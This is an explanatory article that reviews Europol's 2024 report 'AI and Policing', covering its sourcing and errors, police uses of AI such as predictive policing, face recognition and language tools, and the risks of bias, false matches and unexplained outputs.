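# Europol's 2024 report "AI and Policing"

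## What the report is and how it was made

Europol's *AI and policing*, subtitled *The Benefits and Challenges of Artificial Intelligence for Law Enforcement*, surveys what police forces in the European Union can do with artificial intelligence (AI), what can go wrong, and what EU law requires of them. Europol is the EU's police agency, and its Innovation Lab, a small team that follows new technology, produced the report. It came out in September 2024, two months after the EU published its general law on AI, the AI Act. Europol set out to explain both the technology and the new law to the police forces that have to obey it.

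### Europol, its Lab and the Hub

Europol's mission, as stated in its *In Brief*, is to help member states fight serious international and organised crime, cybercrime and terrorism. Much of that help consists of collecting, comparing and passing on information. The EU treaties leave coercive measures such as arrests to national authorities alone, so national officers make the arrests that Europol announces. Europol (2025) puts its workforce at over 1,700 people, who share their premises with more than 300 liaison officers from member states, other countries and international organisations. The agency cannot tell a national force which software to buy or stop using. *AI and Policing* is therefore advice, and Europol disclaims responsibility on the imprint page for how readers use it.

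In October 2019 the EU's justice and home affairs ministers called for an Innovation Lab inside Europol. They wanted one central place for "strategic foresight on disruptive technologies", so that EU policing strategies would take account of future developments. The obvious argument for sharing this work among the 27 member states is money. In *The AI-shift*, an article written jointly with the Lab for a Hungarian interior ministry journal, Dános (2024) argues that national forces have limited resources and that sharing gives them tools they might not be able to build alone.

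In a progress paper for its Management Board, Europol (2023) reported that the Lab had sixteen people in three offices by September 2023. One office runs technical projects, and another handles policy and networks. The third, the Observatory, monitors new technologies, tries to work out what they will mean for police, and publishes the results. It had already covered deepfakes, the metaverse and ChatGPT (the ChatGPT study also exists in a version for law enforcement only). The same paper listed AI as one of four subjects for future in-depth assessments, and *AI and Policing*, which is labelled an "Observatory Report", is evidently the result. Dános describes Europol's foresight work as mainly predicting what criminals will do with AI. *AI and Policing* is slightly unusual for the Observatory because it is about how the police will use AI and contains very little on criminals' use of it.

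The EU Innovation Hub for Internal Security is easily confused with the Lab. The Lab is a team within Europol that works for the police, while the Hub is a network of eight EU agencies and parts of the European Commission and the Council. Its members include the border agency Frontex, the judicial agency Eurojust and the Fundamental Rights Agency, and it covers borders, asylum and justice as well as policing. The Lab hosts the Hub and provides most of its resources. In 2023 Europol still called the Hub "virtual" because only one other agency had committed a full-time member of staff. The report promotes CC4AI, a free tool for checking compliance with the AI Act, which Europol built with four agencies from the Hub and with CENTRIC, a research centre on terrorism and organised crime.

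### Aim, readers and contents

Europol wants the report "to serve as a textbook for internal security practitioners", meaning police officers, analysts and their managers. The main audience is police forces in the EU. In the introduction, Europol also recommends it to policymakers, developers, academics, civil rights advocates and the general public.

"AI and Policing" runs to 59 pages. It opens with a foreword by Europol's executive director, Catherine De Bolle, a summary and fourteen "key takeaways". The next nineteen pages cover applications of AI, from data analysis and facial recognition to software that writes text. Technical limitations get one page, ethical and social issues about five, and the AI Act about ten. The rest consists of recommendations, a short conclusion, a glossary and endnotes. The greater space given to applications than to technical limitations fairly reflects the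 report's enthusiasm for them, although several of the passages on applications include warnings.

Europol deliberately leaves out "how AI algorithms or systems are developed, trained and operated". Europol says this is for accessibility, and the introduction refers readers who want more detail to the endnotes. The Observatory took a different approach a year earlier in Europol's *The Second Quantum Revolution* (2023), where most topics come with a "deep dive" into the technology. The omission is a significant weakness in a textbook, because an officer who has to choose an AI tool, or defend its output in court, needs at least a rough idea of how it was developed and trained.

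### Machine learning and the data protection laws

Nearly everything in the report relies on machine learning, in which software derives its own rule from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Suppose a police force wants to find pictures of weapons on seized phones. Someone collects many thousands of photographs and labels each one "weapon" or "no weapon". The software then produces a label for each photograph, compares it with the right one, and adjusts its internal numbers slightly to reduce the error. After many rounds, the developers freeze those numbers and run the software on photographs that were not in the collection.

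The labelled photographs are the training data, a term missing from the report's glossary. Nobody wrote the rule that this process produces, so it can be hard to say why the software flagged one picture and not another. The quality of the rule also depends on the quality of the examples. Police records contain only the crimes that someone reported or an officer noticed, and Europol acknowledges that this can skew software trained on them.

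The report confuses rule-based systems with machine learning when it discusses predictive policing, the forecasting of crime from past data. Europol writes that predictive policing relies mainly on "rule-based machine learning models", and explains the term in a footnote taken from a company blog. The footnote could mislead a newcomer, because it describes systems that run solely on predetermined rules, as ordinary programs do, while the main text a few lines later describes algorithms that find patterns in historical data.

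Much police training data is also personal data, meaning information about identifiable people. Two EU laws of 2016 govern it. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers companies and public bodies in general. The Law Enforcement Directive covers police, prosecutors and similar authorities when they handle data to prevent, investigate or prosecute crime. A police force therefore follows the GDPR for its payroll and the Directive for its case files. The basic principles are much the same: an authority must have a specific and lawful purpose, take no more data than that purpose needs, and keep it no longer than necessary. The Directive gives police more room to withhold information from a person when telling them would harm an investigation. In one place the report mistakenly calls the GDPR a "Directive". The two differ in legal form, since a regulation applies directly in every member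 state, while each parliament has to write a directive into national law.

Neither law applies to Europol itself. On its website, Europol refers to Regulation (EU) 2018/1725, the data protection law for EU institutions and agencies. The report does not mention this regulation.

The rule about purposes complicates machine learning. Police cannot automatically use a photograph seized as evidence in one case to train software for use in many other cases. Europol had the same problem, so lawmakers amended its founding regulation in 2022 to let it use personal data for research and innovation projects, but only in a separate, protected computing environment.

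### A desk review with 57 endnotes

The report has no section on method and mentions no questionnaire, interviews or tests by Europol. It is therefore a desk review, based on published sources and what the Lab knows about Europol's own systems. It names no authors or contributors, whereas *The Second Quantum Revolution* credits the Commission's Joint Research Centre and Europol's cybercrime centre.

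The report has 57 endnotes, five of which repeat an earlier one, so it cites 52 works. By a rough classification, sixteen notes cite scholarly papers and twelve cite official documents, including EU legislation and two studies of face recognition by the American standards institute NIST. Eight cite Europol's own reports and press releases or a project it helped to run. Seven cite think tanks, mainly RAND and the Royal United Services Institute. The other fourteen cite company pages, a law firm's briefing, blogs and magazine articles. A few of these classifications are debatable, such as that of a consultancy's study on the website of the British regulator Ofcom, but changing them would barely affect the proportions.

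A quarter of the notes cite blogs and magazines, some of them for claims that need stronger sources than definitions do. Europol's source for differences in face recognition accuracy between demographic groups is NIST, which measured them. But it cites a database company's blog for the claim that historical data can embed old prejudices, and a law firm for the feedback loop in which biased data send police back to the same neighbourhoods, although researchers had studied such loops for years. Europol also writes that a Dutch forecasting system helps police to tackle crime more effectively, "as reported by local news", but the endnote cites an academic paper by Oosterloo and van Schie on the system's "politics and biases".

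Other claims have no source. The report's "real-world use cases" for face recognition are five short anecdotes, on subjects such as a cold case, a terrorist suspect and cash machine fraud, with no places, dates or references. They may well come from real investigations, but readers cannot check. The only operational results with figures concern EncroChat, an encrypted phone network that French and Dutch police broke into, and those figures come from Europol's press office.

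The report also shows signs of a long drafting period. The executive summary calls the AI Act "forthcoming", and the introduction relies on a European Parliament press release from June 2023 for the limits on biometric identification, while the legal chapter cites the final text of the Act. The same chapter dates the Act's publication to 12 July 2025, ten months after the report appeared; the correct year is 2024. Another endnote credits the European Parliament with a study that, according to Europol's progress paper, the consultancy EY wrote for the Commission.

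The report is good evidence of what Europol believes police could do with AI, how it interprets the AI Act, and which tools it offers. It is also a useful introduction to the literature. It cannot show that a given tool works, how often it errs, how many forces use it, or whether the same money would have done more good elsewhere. Answering those questions requires trials, audits or surveys. For example, Europol writes that AI can match fingerprints "with a high degree of accuracy" but gives no error rate, so the claim is best read as a statement of what the agency expects.

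### Adviser and developer

Europol advises police on AI and also builds, uses and distributes it. Dános describes how in-house data scientists support analysts with models that tag millions of images and extract names, phone numbers and bank accounts from text. Other models search for details such as the logo on a brick of cocaine. The Lab also runs the Europol Tool Repository, from which police forces download free software. In September 2023, the repository had 24 tools and more than 1,500 users. The Lab's top priority for the following two years was a protected environment, made possible by the 2022 amendment, where Europol and national forces would train algorithms on data from real investigations.

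According to Europol, the Lab's Observatory helped set up and manage a group of AI experts that aimed to be "the voice of EU law enforcement" in discussions of the proposed AI Act. The office that explains the Act to police had therefore also helped organise their side of the debate, which is relevant context where the report welcomes the Act's exceptions for live facial recognition "from a law enforcement standpoint".

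People who build a tool often know best where it fails. Dános, for instance, warns that the top match in an AI search is only the closest one in the available dataset and may not be the person sought. Detectives should hear this from a colleague. But Europol has built its strategy around innovation, so it has reasons to want police AI to succeed. The report is open about Europol's tools and presents them as examples to follow. It does not discuss how Europol's interest in the success of police AI might influence its advice.

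### Which printing to cite, and how readers received it

Europol's *AI and policing* (2024) circulates in two printings. The one to cite has ISBN 978-92-95236-35-6 and DOI 10.2813/0321023, and the German library ZBW catalogues the report under those numbers. The other has ISBN 978-92-95220-92-8 and DOI 10.2813/42230, which belong to *The Second Quantum Revolution*. The suggested citation in both printings is also for the quantum report. Presumably someone reused that report's imprint page as a template, then corrected the numbers in one printing but left the citation line unchanged in both. A correct reference reads: Europol (2024), *AI and policing: The benefits and challenges of artificial intelligence for law enforcement*, Europol Innovation Lab observatory report, Publications Office of the European Union, Luxembourg, DOI 10.2813/0321023.

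In the trade press, Infosecurity Magazine quoted Europol's phrase about generative AI, a "treasure trove of possibilities", in its headline. Biometric Update contrasted the report's case for facial recognition with growing concern over civil rights. Riehle's *Europol Report* (2024), in the law journal *eucrim*, covered all fourteen takeaways without criticising any. *The Future of Policing* (2026), a policy brief on the report from Neapolis University Pafos in Cyprus, came out more than a year after the report.

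## The police uses of AI it surveys

"AI and Policing" spends nineteen pages on applications of AI. Most of the software it describes sorts material that police already hold, searches it for matches, or uses it to make forecasts. A smaller part writes text.

### EncroChat and the analysis of large datasets

EncroChat sold phones for about EUR 1,000 each. The phones sent encrypted messages, deleted them automatically and let owners wipe the device remotely. French and Dutch police broke into the network in 2020 with Europol's support. According to Europol, investigators intercepted, shared and analysed over 115 million conversations among an estimated 60,000 or more users. Police arrested 6,558 people, including 197 "High Value Targets", seized EUR 739.7 million in criminal funds and froze another EUR 154.1 million in assets.

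Europol presents these results as proof of what large-scale data analysis can do, and credits "advanced analytics" with finding the patterns and connections that led to the arrests. But it names no model, does not describe what any software did with the messages, and does not estimate how many arrests depended on it. Most of the result probably came from the interception itself. The users thought nobody else could read their messages, and a detective can find a lot in such material with search terms and a list of phone numbers. Software must have helped with the volume, since no team could read 115 million conversations one by one. Measuring how much of that help came from AI would require comparing cases where detectives had it with cases where they had only ordinary search, and Europol makes no such comparison.

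Europol's own machine learning work on the data did not contribute to the arrests. Computer Weekly's *Hungry for data*, an investigation based on internal documents, describes this work and quotes papers from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU bodies handle personal data. Europol planned to build seven models and run them once over the whole EncroChat dataset to reduce the number of messages analysts had to check. It never put them into operation, because its mandate at the time did not cover developing and deploying AI for criminal investigations. National forces may have had their own AI tools.

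The same episode weakens Europol's claim that EncroChat shows such analysis is possible within European data protection and human rights standards, "with consultation from" the EDPS. According to Computer Weekly, Europol at first resisted the consultation, arguing that its machine learning was not a new type of processing with specific risks for people's rights. The EDPS opened the procedure anyway, and Europol paused development. In September 2021 ten inspectors went to Europol's headquarters in The Hague. They found that staff had written almost no documentation for monitoring the training while they were building the models. Europol gave the EDPS development documents, but staff had written all of them after the work stopped. The EDPS also noted that Europol had not considered the risks of bias and statistical inaccuracy.

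The inspection covered only the models, not the interception or the transfer of messages to national police, so it does not show that the operation as a whole broke data protection law. Still, EncroChat is a poor example of compliant AI, and few readers would guess what had happened from the word "consultation".

Europol also argues that software can protect privacy by pulling names and phone numbers out of messages without anyone reading them. This is partly right, because fewer officers see private conversations. But the software still has to scan every message, and EU law counts that as processing personal data too.

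Police can also use similar tools on the open internet. The software collects posts from websites and social media, converts them to a common format, and flags material such as possible terrorist propaganda for an officer to review. Europol calls the applications "limitless". It identifies the main difficulty as too much data and too little time, citing a blog post about competitive intelligence for businesses.

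### Predictive policing and the list of six countries

"AI and Policing" describes predictive policing as a two-step process. Police first collect data on the time, place and type of past crimes, sometimes adding socio-economic figures and "opportunity variables", such as how close a house is to a motorway. An algorithm then searches the data for patterns that tend to go with crime and uses them to produce risk scores. These scores can be for places and times (area-based systems) or for people (individual-based systems).

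Much of this passage follows Storbeck's 2022 paper for the European Crime Prevention Network, *Artificial intelligence and predictive policing*. The puzzling phrase "rule-based machine learning models" also comes from that paper, where Storbeck uses it to contrast such models with deep learning. More seriously, Europol writes that individual-based prediction has gained traction in the Netherlands, Germany, Austria, France, Estonia and Romania, but Storbeck lists the same six countries, in the same order, as users of any kind of predictive policing. According to Storbeck, only Estonia and Romania try to predict who will offend.

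The national systems differ considerably. Germany's Precobs forecasts residential burglary, usually from five years of records. The French system uses seven to ten years of complaints, crime statistics, and burglary and car theft locations to shade a map from blue to red. Estonia also uses data on border crossings and unnatural deaths, and Romania uses records from probation and social services.

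Europol's version implies that police in six EU countries were rating individuals, but the source supports this for only two. This is a serious error in a textbook because rating a person is more intrusive than rating a street, and the AI Act treats the two differently.

The Netherlands did have an individual-based tool, called RTI-G, which predicted whether a person would become violent. Erasmus University Rotterdam's *Police cease using algorithm that predicts future violent behaviour* reports that police had used it since 2015 without evaluating its effectiveness. Until mid-2017 it consistently gave higher scores to people with Antillean, Moroccan or Somali backgrounds. The police dropped it in 2023, so it no longer supported Europol's list when the report came out.

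### The Crime Anticipation System

Europol's main example is a different Dutch tool, the Crime Anticipation System (CAS). Rienks and Schuilenburg (2020) classify it as "predictive mapping", meaning it forecasts where and when crime may occur. Amsterdam police developed it in 2014, and it later spread across the country.

The Dutch government's Algorithm Register, under *Crime Anticipation System (CAS)*, explains how the latest version worked. The software divided a police team's area into squares of 125 by 125 metres. For each square it counted the incidents of a given type of crime in or around it over twelve weeks, and the known suspects of that type of crime who lived nearby. A logistic regression model then turned the counts into a probability. In its simplest form, such a model looks like this:

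p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = a + b·x + c·y

Here x is the number of incidents, y is the number of suspects, and a, b and c are weights that the software fits to past records. If burglaries have tended to follow other burglaries nearby, b is positive and a square with several recent burglaries gets a higher p. A map showed the squares with raised risk for up to four types of crime at once. Staff at the team's information hub combined the map with other police information and recommended where to send officers.

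CAS uses ordinary statistics, and the register lists it under "other algorithms". Its simplicity is arguably a virtue, because police can check what a model with a few weights is doing. But it also makes CAS a modest example of the "transformative" technology that Europol describes.

The description was also out of date. Europol wrote in 2024 that CAS added information about neighbourhoods and their inhabitants to the crime records. The Dutch justice minister, van Weel (2026), told parliament in *Antwoorden Kamervragen over het artikel 'Politie stapte in stilte af van algoritme'* that police had used such statistics only until 2022. They covered income, age, household composition and socio-economic status by neighbourhood. According to Waag, a Dutch research institute, CAS also included a "non-Western background" category until 2016.

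Europol's source for the benefits of CAS is Oosterloo and van Schie's *The Politics and Biases of the "Crime Anticipation System" of the Dutch Police* (2018), which Europol calls "local news" and misdates to 2022. Oosterloo and van Schie examined the categories in the data CAS takes from the central crime database, the municipal population register and the national statistics office. They argued that CAS reproduces existing ideas and biases about suspects and crimes. Because their paper is a critique of the data and its categories, it doesn't support Europol's claim, but it also doesn't show that CAS failed to reduce crime. Van Schie later used CAS as a case study in policing in a dissertation, *The Datafication of Race-Ethnicity*.

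Some news reports did give figures. DutchNews' *Dutch police to use data mining to predict burglary and muggings* (2017) reported that 20% of burglaries in the Amsterdam trial took place inside the highlighted areas, or 40% when bordering areas were included. Whether 20% is good depends on how much of the city the software, CAS, highlighted. If it highlighted 3%, the forecast was far better than chance, but if it highlighted 20%, the forecast was no better than picking areas at random. The figure measures how well CAS predicted where burglaries would happen, not whether extra patrols prevented any.

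The Dutch police academy, the Politieacademie, studied the introduction of predictive policing in four pilot teams, in Enschede, Groningen-Noord, Hoefkade and Hoorn. Years later, in March 2026, the minister, van Weel, told parliament that CAS had made a positive contribution in various teams but that its exact operational benefit was unclear. An MP had asked whether CAS ever had clear goals and measurable criteria for success, and van Weel replied that the results of preventive measures are generally hard to measure. The police had reviewed CAS against newer quality standards, found that it fell short, and decided that repairing it would take more effort than it was worth. They began phasing it out on 1 December 2025, about fifteen months after Europol presented it as a model. In August 2026 the Dutch investigative outlet Follow the Money covered the system in an article headlined *Politie-algoritme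 'voorspelde' jarenlang misdaad. Zonder bewijs dat het werkte* ("Police algorithm 'predicted' crime for years. Without proof that it worked") (Debrauwer and Davidson, 2026).

The minister also assured parliament that CAS flagged areas, never persons, and that its crime data came from reports by citizens and businesses. The output does cover only areas, but the Algorithm Register lists nearby suspects among the inputs. A street could therefore score higher because police had suspected people who lived there, even if those suspicions were wrong. The police say they received no indication of actual discrimination, though Amnesty International had warned that CAS might absorb and amplify prejudice.

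In a separate passage on resource planning, Europol suggests that AI could also design patrol routes that vary by hour and day of the week. It advises forces to check afterwards whether the predictions matched events. This is sensible, though the experience with CAS suggests that forces should agree on how to test the predictions before they start.

### Language tools and SIENA

Natural language processing is software that handles human language. The five tools that matter most in Europol's account all work on text police already have, such as witness statements, crime reports or messages from a seized phone.

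| Tool | What the software does | Example of the result |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | Gives each text a label from a fixed list | Subtypes of money laundering |
| Clustering | Turns texts into points in a mathematical space and groups those that lie close together, with no labels | A new burglary method, such as hooking keys through letterboxes |
| Name extraction | Marks persons, organisations, vehicles and similar items | A list of the people in a crime report |
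| Summarising | Copies out key sentences or writes new, shorter ones | A short version of a long police report |
| Machine translation | Produces the same text in another language | A foreign police message in English |

Classification finds more texts that fit categories the police have already defined. Clustering is more useful when offenders change their methods, but it only groups similar texts, and an analyst has to work out what they have in common. Europol cites one research paper for both and gives no figures on how often the tools assign the wrong label or miss a name.

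Simple language tools can help before an investigation starts. The Dutch police have one called Smart Choice Help for victims of online trade fraud. According to its Algorithm Register entry, updated in November 2025, the system checks a victim's report as they fill it in and prompts them for missing information. It then recommends continuing with the report or taking another step.

"AI and Policing" prefers summarisation software that writes new sentences to software that copies extracts, because copied extracts can be ungrammatical. It says police can have concise summaries "without sacrificing accuracy". For police work, though, invented content is a more serious problem than bad grammar. A summary made of copied sentences may omit something important or take it out of context, but a witness or officer wrote every sentence in it. Software that writes its own sentences can add things nobody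 said. The report later warns that large language models invent facts, and these models are now a common way to produce such summaries.

Translation is the most clearly practical use. SIENA, Europol's secure message network, connects law enforcement agencies in 51 countries and 14 international organisations. Its users can translate text from their own language into English in real time, so an investigator in Helsinki can write in Finnish and a colleague in Lisbon can read the message in English.

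Europol calls these translations "fast, accurate, and context-aware" but reports no tests and does not say how quality varies between languages. It also expects automated translation to reduce "language bias" in evidence, but cites no source. Criminals' slang and code words are the obvious difficulty. If a dealer uses the word for a cake to mean a kilo of cocaine, a literal translation will read naturally but mislead anyone who relies on it. Such errors may be acceptable when an officer is deciding which of 500 messages to read first. Before a translation goes to court, someone who knows the language should check it against the original.

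### Face recognition

Face recognition software finds a face in an image, converts its features into a list of numbers, and measures how close that list is to the lists for faces in a database. Police get a ranked set of candidates, or an alert when the similarity passes a chosen threshold.

Europol distinguishes two ways of using face recognition. In a retrospective search, an investigator compares a picture of an unknown person, perhaps from a security camera, with a reference database such as custody photographs. In live face recognition, cameras scan everyone who passes and compare them with a watch-list. Some live systems immediately discard the images of people who do not match, but they have to scan those people first, so a live search affects far more people than a search for one face in a recording. Europol says British forces and some in the EU have tried live systems "with varying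 degrees of success", but does not say which forces or what counted as success.

The five undocumented "real-world use cases" do not fill this gap. In one, a camera image stored from a murder investigation produces a match two years later in another. In a second, faces on an offender's computer match known victims and lead police to a wider child abuse network. The other three concern a tip-off about a possible terrorist, contacts found on a suspect's phone, and a fraudster at cash machines. The introductory lines call several of them "scenarios", which may be more accurate.

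All five examples are retrospective searches. Europol argues that live recognition is useful for preventing terrorist attacks and finding missing children, but gives no example of it doing either. All five searches also had good or promising results. A fair picture would include searches that found nobody or pointed to the wrong person.

According to Computer Weekly, Europol itself has tested and bought several commercial face recognition tools since 2016, and by mid-2020 its in-house system could access about a million facial images. In October 2024, a month after the report came out, it signed a contract for NeoFace Watch, made by the Japanese company NEC. The EDPS had asked for a six-month pilot to settle on an acceptable accuracy threshold. Europol had supported its choice with two studies by NIST, the American standards institute, but one of them did not use images from the internet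 or surveillance cameras, the kind Europol would be searching. NEC replied that its product ranked as the most accurate in the world in NIST's latest tests. Both statements can be true, so a force should test a product on the kind of images it uses before buying it.

Europol covers fingerprints, voices, irises and gait more briefly. The Dutch system HAVANK is an example of established fingerprint matching. According to the Algorithm Register, it converts finger and palm prints into codes and compares them with those of suspects and convicts. Europol hopes that AI will also "predict missing portions" of smudged prints from crime scenes. This could be dangerous, because the software would fill the gaps with what prints usually look like, and an examiner might then find a match based on ridges that nobody left at the scene.

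### Age estimation in child abuse material

Investigators of child abuse often have more images and video than they can review, and much of it is distressing. Software that estimates a person's age or age band from a picture lets police look first at files that seem to show children. Europol discusses this software under biometric categorisation, which sorts people by bodily traits without identifying them, and adds that related tools can hide victims' faces in images.

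There is a strong case for automating some police work. Computer Weekly reports that in October 2023 Europol deployed a system called EU Cares, which takes in reports of suspected child sexual abuse material from an American clearing house, checks them against Europol's records and forwards them to member states. Staff had done this by hand until there were too many reports. By January 2025 the system had sent out 780,000 referrals.

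However, the number of reports is a poor guide to the number of crimes. Germany's federal police, who receive such reports directly from the American clearing house, found that 48.3% of the 205,728 they received in 2024 were not relevant under criminal law. That figure does not include a count of mistakes about age, but people still have much to check after the first sorting.

Europol says that some AI tools identify minors more accurately than human analysts, but it cites no study. The hard cases are people around the age of eighteen, where an error of two years can change the legal status of an image. After the EDPS warned that NeoFace Watch, a facial recognition system, might be less accurate for minors, Europol excluded children under twelve from its processing. Recognising a child's face and estimating a child's age are separate tasks, so the warning does not prove that age estimation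 fails. But it suggests that good results on adults are not enough to show that a tool works on children.

### Digital forensics

In digital forensics, police copy the contents of a phone or computer and search them for evidence. AI can sort the pictures by content, restore fragments of deleted files and link activity across several devices. Europol also mentions hash values, short codes that software calculates from a file's contents. Police can use these to find exact copies of known files without AI, but they need an AI image classifier to recognise a weapon in a photograph that no one has catalogued. Europol's claim that such tools "ensure no piece of vital visual evidence goes unnoticed" is wrong as a general statement, since any classifier will miss some pictures.

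The claim about encryption is weaker still. Europol writes that AI can speed up decryption by recognising patterns and "narrowing down possible encryption keys", but gives no source. Looking for patterns makes sense for passwords, because people choose names, dates and favourite words. A properly generated encryption key is random, so it has no pattern to find. By December 2026, AI had found mathematical weaknesses in some cryptography, but these were flaws in the methods, not patterns in randomly generated keys.

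### Generative AI

Europol covers two kinds of software that produce new material. One is the generative adversarial network, which has two parts trained against each other. For example, one part generates fake images and the other is trained to detect them. Police could use artificial faces or fingerprints made this way to test a biometric system without using real people's data. But if the fakes lack the blur and bad angles of real camera images, the test will overstate how well the system works.

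Europol suggests that large language models could draft reports, summarise documents, help with online research and introduce investigators to an unfamiliar type of crime. It wants forces to run them in a secure environment and to assess their effects on fundamental rights.

Europol proposes retrieval-augmented generation as a remedy for invented answers. When an officer asks a question, the software searches a chosen collection of documents and passes the most relevant extracts to the model, which uses them to write its answer. If the system also shows the extracts, the officer can check the answer against them. Europol calls this a "potential solution" to some of the problems, but two sentences later writes that it ensures accurate and up-to-date content. Only the first description is right, because the search can miss the relevant page and the model can misread the one it finds.

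Retrieval poses a further problem for police, which Europol does not mention. It works best when the documents are reliable, as with statutes or procedural manuals. A case file contains false alibis, honest mistakes and rumours, so an answer can repeat the file accurately and still be false. Europol does want forces to explore retrieval on investigation data, methodically and within the law.

More recent Dutch practice gives some idea of how police use AI to support their thinking. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *AI Justice Atlas* describes AI in Dutch criminal proceedings as mainly a support for human decisions. In August 2026, Nieuws.nl's *Politie zet AI 'Al Capone' in en vindt plots nieuwe sporen* reported on Al Capone, a tool that suggests leads in complex environmental crime cases. Detectives using it found up to nine new lines of enquiry per case, even in investigations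 that had been running for over a year. Some or all of these leads may go nowhere, so a better measure of the tool's usefulness would be how many produce evidence.

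## The risks it names and what it recommends

*AI and Policing* warns of biased results, mistaken identifications, outputs nobody can explain, and loss of privacy. For nearly all of these, it recommends auditing the software and having a person check its output, which works much better for some of the risks than for others.

### Bias and the feedback loop

Badly divided patrols can produce crime records that seem to justify them. Suppose two districts each have 100 offences a year. Police send 70 patrols to District A and 30 to District B, and each patrol detects one offence. The records show 70 offences in A and 30 in B, so A seems to have needed more patrols. Software that learns from these records may recommend a similar split the next year, which Europol calls a feedback loop.

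What happens next depends on how the software uses the records and how many offences victims report. The table shows District A's share of patrols under three assumptions.

| Assumption | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patrols follow recorded crime exactly | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Software exaggerates differences in the records | 70% | 84% | 97% |
| Victims report half of all offences in both districts | 70% | 57% | 52% |

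If patrols simply follow the records, the original mistake persists. Software that exaggerates differences makes it worse. If it divides patrols according to the squares of the recorded figures, 70² to 30², District A soon has nearly all of them. Reports from victims reduce the mistake, because they arrive whether or not police are nearby. If patrols detect 70% and 30% of the offences that victims do not report, the first year's records show 85 and 65 offences rather than 70 and 30.

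Europol wants every system assessed in depth before police use it. In this example, an audit of the crime records alone would not reveal the problem, because the records don't show how many offences police missed. Patrol logs would help, because they show that each patrol finds one offence, whichever district it covers. Police could also patrol at random for a few weeks and compare the results, or run a victimisation survey, which asks a random sample of residents what crimes they have experienced and whether they reported them.

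The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) tested such loops on invented data in *Bias in Algorithms* (2022). One simulation had two districts with equal crime and an initial patrol split of 20% to 80%. When patrols were assigned in proportion to recorded crime, the split never changed. When the researchers used naive Bayes, a basic machine learning method, the second district had all the patrols after about 40 weeks. Even when the patrols started out evenly split, the model eventually sent all of them to one district. Chance determined which one, and each district got all the patrols in five of ten runs. Logistic regression, the method behind the Dutch Crime Anticipation System, behaved the same way.

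A larger simulation covered 25 neighbourhoods and sent most patrols to those with the highest predicted crime. The true crime rate was the same everywhere, but the historical data showed rates 50% higher in five neighbourhoods. After a simulated year, predicted crime had risen in those five and fallen elsewhere. In a separate run with accurate historical data, the software still came to overestimate crime in the neighbourhoods with the most crime.

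Europol proposes standardised data collection and "data cleansing and enrichment" as a remedy, but the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) found that correcting historical data did not seem very effective on its own. Limiting how extreme the predictions could become had some success, as did higher reporting rates. Reporting helps less when rates differ between districts, because police can end up concentrating on a district where people report more crime but suffer less of it.

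The simulations are deliberately crude. They assume that a police visit makes detection five times as likely, and they don't include officers who might disagree with the map. They show how a feedback loop can form but don't measure how often this happens in real police forces. Abandoning the software would not necessarily remove the problem. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026), which modelled Baltimore, found feedback loops in predictive policing but also found similar problems in conventional hot-spots policing, where police concentrate on places with a lot of recorded crime.

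Europol cites the FRA study only for its experiment on software that detects offensive speech. FRA found that the software could flag harmless sentences such as "I am Muslim". That is a useful warning about language tools, but the study's chapter on policing would have been far more relevant to Europol's readers.

### False matches, and who gets them

Live face recognition can produce mostly false alerts even when its error rate is low, because so few people in the crowd are wanted. Suppose cameras scan 100,000 people, 20 of whom are on a watch-list. If the software detects 90% of those 20 and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else, police receive 18 correct alerts and about 100 false ones, so only about 15% of the alerts are right. A stricter threshold that cut the false alarm rate to 0.01% would reduce the false alerts to about ten, but it would probably also miss more of the wanted people.

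Europol writes that a face recognition result is "merely an indication" that two people look similar to a certain degree. It should not count as probable cause for arrest unless a person has reviewed it and other information, such as fingerprints, supports it. This is a good rule because, in the example, an officer who arrested everyone the software flagged would be wrong more than five times out of six.

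The rule protects people less before an arrest. To get fingerprints or check an identity, officers usually have to stop someone, so up to 100 innocent people in the example could have to explain themselves to the police. A reviewer can first dismiss some alerts by comparing the two pictures, but these comparisons are hard for humans too, because the software has picked out the people in the crowd who most resemble someone on the list. FRA also warns that officers may trust an algorithm's output too much to review it properly. A force could check this by recording how often its reviewers reject an alert and how often they turn out to be right, but Europol does not suggest doing so.

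The 2019 NIST study, which Europol cites without giving its figures, found that false match rates often differed between demographic groups by a factor of ten to more than a hundred. Rates of missed matches differed much less, often by a factor below three.

More recent British figures show that large gaps persist in software that police use. The National Physical Laboratory tested the tool for retrospective searches of the UK's Police National Database, and the results came out in December 2025. At one of the lower thresholds, the false positive rate was 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people, 5.5% for black people overall and 9.9% for black women. Other products or settings may do much better or worse, so a force needs results for its own software at the threshold it intends to use.

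Such differences matter for Europol's claim that live recognition allows targeted interventions "while avoiding disproportionate stop and search measures based on race or ethnicity", and that this significantly reduces the likelihood of discrimination. Europol gives no source for the claim, but it is plausible, because an officer looking for one particular person has less reason to act on a hunch about someone's appearance.

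Suppose the crowd of 100,000 includes a minority of 20,000 people, and the false alarm rate is 0.3% for them and 0.05% for everyone else. The overall rate is still about 0.1%, but about 60 of the 100 false alerts are for members of the minority. An innocent member of the minority is six times as likely to trigger an alert as an innocent member of the majority, even if every officer behaves impartially.

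The effect on stops also depends on who is on the watch-list, where police put the cameras, and whether alerts replace ordinary stops or add to them. Testing Europol's claim would require comparing stops by ethnic group in similar areas with and without live recognition. Without that comparison, a police force should not use the claim to justify buying a system.

### Unexplained outputs and who answers for them

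Europol devotes a full-page box to the "black box" problem, the difficulty of explaining why machine learning software produced a particular output. It argues that officers and the people affected need to understand why software rates someone as a threat or recommends extra patrols. Europol hopes explainable AI, a set of methods for showing which parts of the input influenced the result, will make this possible.

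These methods may help developers find faults, but they are less useful for judging a single match. An explanation might show that the software relied on the eyes and jaw, but a court would learn more from a test of how often the same software, at the same threshold, mistakes one person for another in images of similar quality. Europol calls for explanations much more strongly than for error rates.

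Explainable AI also doesn't prevent trade secrecy, since a supplier can keep even a very simple model confidential. Europol mentions this obstacle in two sentences and proposes no remedy. According to FRA, trade secrecy and a lack of data prevent researchers from testing how commercial policing algorithms work, and officers may not have the information to spot errors. A police force can best address this before the purchase, when it can still make access for independent testers a condition of the contract.

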